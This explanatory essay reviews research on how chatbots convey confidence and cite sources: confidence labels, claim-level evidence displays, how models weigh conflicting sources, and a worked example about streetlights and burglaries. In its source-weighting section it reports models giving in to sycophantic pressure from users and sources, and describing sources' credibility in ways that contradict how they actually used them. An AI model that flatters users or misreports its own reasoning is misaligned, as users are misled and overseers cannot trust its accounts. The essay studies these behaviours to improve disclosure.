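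When a chatbot expressed low confidence, people believed its right and wrong answers less by about the same amount. Expressing low confidence would therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if chatbots did it more often when they were wrong. A well-calibrated indicator might be useful even if each label has only a small effect, but the experiment didn't test one because it varied confidence and accuracy independently. It also can't show how much links help, because participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources.

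When participants then learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected how much they trusted the chatbot. The indicators may still help people who don't yet know whether an answer is correct. After participants learned the truth, trust fell by 0.57 points if the chatbot had expressed high confidence, compared with 0.41 points if it had expressed low confidence.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A label such as "85% confident" could therefore discourage the checking it was meant to prompt.

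In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, about 95% said they verified AI answers at least sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did. This is compatible with the low rate of checking in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because someone who checks one answer in ten can honestly say they sometimes verify.

### Showing the evidence claim by claim

If people don't open links because it takes too much effort, an interface could put the evidence next to the claim. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for questions about scientific papers. The system breaks the papers into claims in advance, breaks each AI answer into claims, and matches the two. Readers can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and evidence from the paper. The display also marks answer claims that lack support and lists relevant claims the answer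 left out.

In the study, 26 NASA researchers edited two AI-written drafts about missions to Mars, with a chatbot to help them check the papers. They used PaperTrail for one draft. For the other, they used a simpler display that linked sentences to passages in the papers. Average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler display, a statistically significant difference. But participants kept about as much of the AI's wording with both displays (0.75 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no changes). They also rated PaperTrail less usable (4.48 compared with 5.05).

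Martin-Boyle and colleagues interpret this as a gap between trust and behaviour, in which people lack the time or mental energy to act on their doubts. The result resembles many cases in which a label lowers opinions of a source more than it changes belief in what the source said. But their measure of reliance counts only changes in wording, so correcting a false number would hardly affect it, even though that might be the most important edit in the draft. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

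PaperTrail's answers took about 90 seconds on average, which would be too slow for most everyday questions. The display might be more practical if it showed details only for important or doubtful claims, but the study didn't test this.

### Does the model itself weigh its sources well?

A model selects which sources to follow before a reader sees any citation. Schuster and colleagues studied this selection in 13 models with public weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They gave each model two tables that differed on one detail of an invented person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how much the source names changed the probability of each answer.

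Overall, the models gave most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured sources with more readers or followers. These preferences are reasonable starting assumptions, but they apply to general types of source. The researchers didn't test whether the models would discount a newspaper with a record of false stories.

Repetition could reverse the models' preference for government sources. When a table from a social media user appeared twice, all 13 models gave it more weight than a conflicting table from a government agency. When the table appeared once under two users' names, most of the preference for the government remained. The models therefore seemed to respond more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. A web search can easily return many copies of one story, so this weakness could affect real answers.

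Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped only partly. Retraining one small model, Gemma-3-4B, and also prompting it to consider credibility worked better. This combination reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 73% of the model's original preferences between sources.

Asking a model to rate its sources may not reveal how it used them. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source was more credible, their answers significantly contradicted their earlier behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. A chatbot could therefore describe a source as unreliable in an answer that relies on it.

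Newer models respond to information about a source's record. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. They added a source's claim that a wrong option was right, along with the percentage of earlier questions that source had answered correctly. The higher the percentage, the more often the models switched to the wrong answer. When the user and an outside source each supported a different wrong option, the models switched to the outside source's option more often than to the user's.

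A model can reason correctly and still switch to a wrong answer. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the option suggested by a source 0.05, or odds of 16 to 1. If the source is right half the time and its errors are spread evenly, it is nine times as likely to suggest that option when the option is correct as when the model's answer is correct. The odds still favour the model's answer by 16 to 9, so the model should keep it. If the source is right 90% of the time, that factor rises to 81. The odds then favour the suggested option by about 5 to 1, and the model should switch, even if the source is wrong this time.

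Shapira and colleagues also tested correct suggestions in cases where the model's first answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 was much less likely than Sonnet 5 to be misled by incorrect suggestions or to accept correct ones. Across both kinds, Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

A chatbot's tendency to agree with users' false claims may share a mechanism with its tendency to accept accurate corrections. In two small open models, removing 1,000 weights that contributed to agreeing with false claims also made the models less likely to accept accurate corrections from reliable sources. Developers who train a chatbot to resist its users might therefore make it less willing to revise a claim when a good source contradicts it.

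These errors matter for disclosure because citations can hide them. If a model gives a widely copied rumour more weight than police figures, it can cite the rumour accurately and leave out the police figures. The answer would be wrong even though all its links worked and its quotations matched their sources.

### One answer written three ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the town's new streetlights led to more burglaries. The chatbot finds police statistics showing 400 burglaries in the year before the change and 404 in the year after. It also finds a *Herald* report that burglaries rose 12%. The *Herald* compared winter months with summer months, and a company that sells the old lamps paid for its analysis. The chatbot could present this evidence in three ways.

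| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "Burglaries rose by 12% after the change. Police recorded 404 burglaries in the following year. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." |
| Bare citations | "Burglaries rose by 12% after the change (link to the *Herald*). Police recorded 404 burglaries in the following year (link to police statistics)." |
| Doubt beside the claim | "Burglaries rose by only 1%, from 400 to 404, according to police statistics. The *Herald* reported a 12% rise, but it compared winter with summer, and a company that sells the old lamps paid for its analysis." (links to both) |

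The blanket disclaimer applies equally to the sound police count and the misleading 12%. Readers will doubt both figures if they take it seriously and believe both if they ignore it, so it can't help them tell which to trust. It may also have little effect at all, like the notice that AI systems may be biased, which did not detectably weaken a chatbot's influence.

The bare citations show readers that the two figures come from different places. But readers will probably trust the answer more because it has links, and most won't open them. The links also work less well here than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the *Herald* did report a 12% rise. A reader who opens that link will find the claim confirmed, and will discover the problem only by noticing the flawed comparison or looking up the earlier police figures.

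The third answer gives the reason for doubt and a better figure in the text itself. The best support comes from Ecker and colleagues' fictional news reports, in which a correction combined with a conflict of interest removed nearly all of a false claim's influence. But a person in the story made that correction, and researchers haven't established whether people would accept the same information from a chatbot.

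The table lists the choices behind the third answer and what researchers still need to test.

| Choice | Evidence for it | Still untested in AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Put the doubt beside the claim | People noticed contradictions within an explanation, while most never opened a link (Kim and colleagues) | Whether such notes improve discernment over many answers |
| Give a specific reason | Evidence of fraud or a conflict of interest lowered belief in scientists' claims, but a reputation for sloppiness hardly did | Whether readers believe a chatbot's account of a source's faults |
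| Include the correct figure | Corrections worked better than discrediting the source alone | Whether this holds for subjects on which people have firm opinions |
| Link both sources | Links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points (Kim and colleagues) | Whether links help when the cited page contains the error |
| Put the correct figure first | No direct evidence, and in one experiment a warning placed after a message worked better at first but then faded | Which order works best, immediately and weeks later |
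| Add notes only to doubtful claims | A more detailed display was less usable (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Whether claims without a note then seem more credible than they should |

It is also unclear whether the answer should mention the 12% figure. A reader who has already seen it in the *Herald* needs to know why it is wrong, but other readers could learn the true figure without it, and mentioning it might make the false claim more familiar to them. The chatbot could include the *Herald*'s claim when the user asks about it or when it has spread widely, but no experiment described here has compared these policies.

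The main risk is that the chatbot casts doubt on the wrong source. A blanket disclaimer does little harm when the answer is sound, but a specific accusation against an accurate newspaper could make readers reject true reports, including ones the chatbot never mentioned. The models that gave too much weight to repeated claims could make this mistake if many websites copied an unfair attack. The note should therefore link to the evidence for its criticism as well as to the source it criticises. In this case, that means the *Herald*'s own dates and a record of who paid for its analysis.
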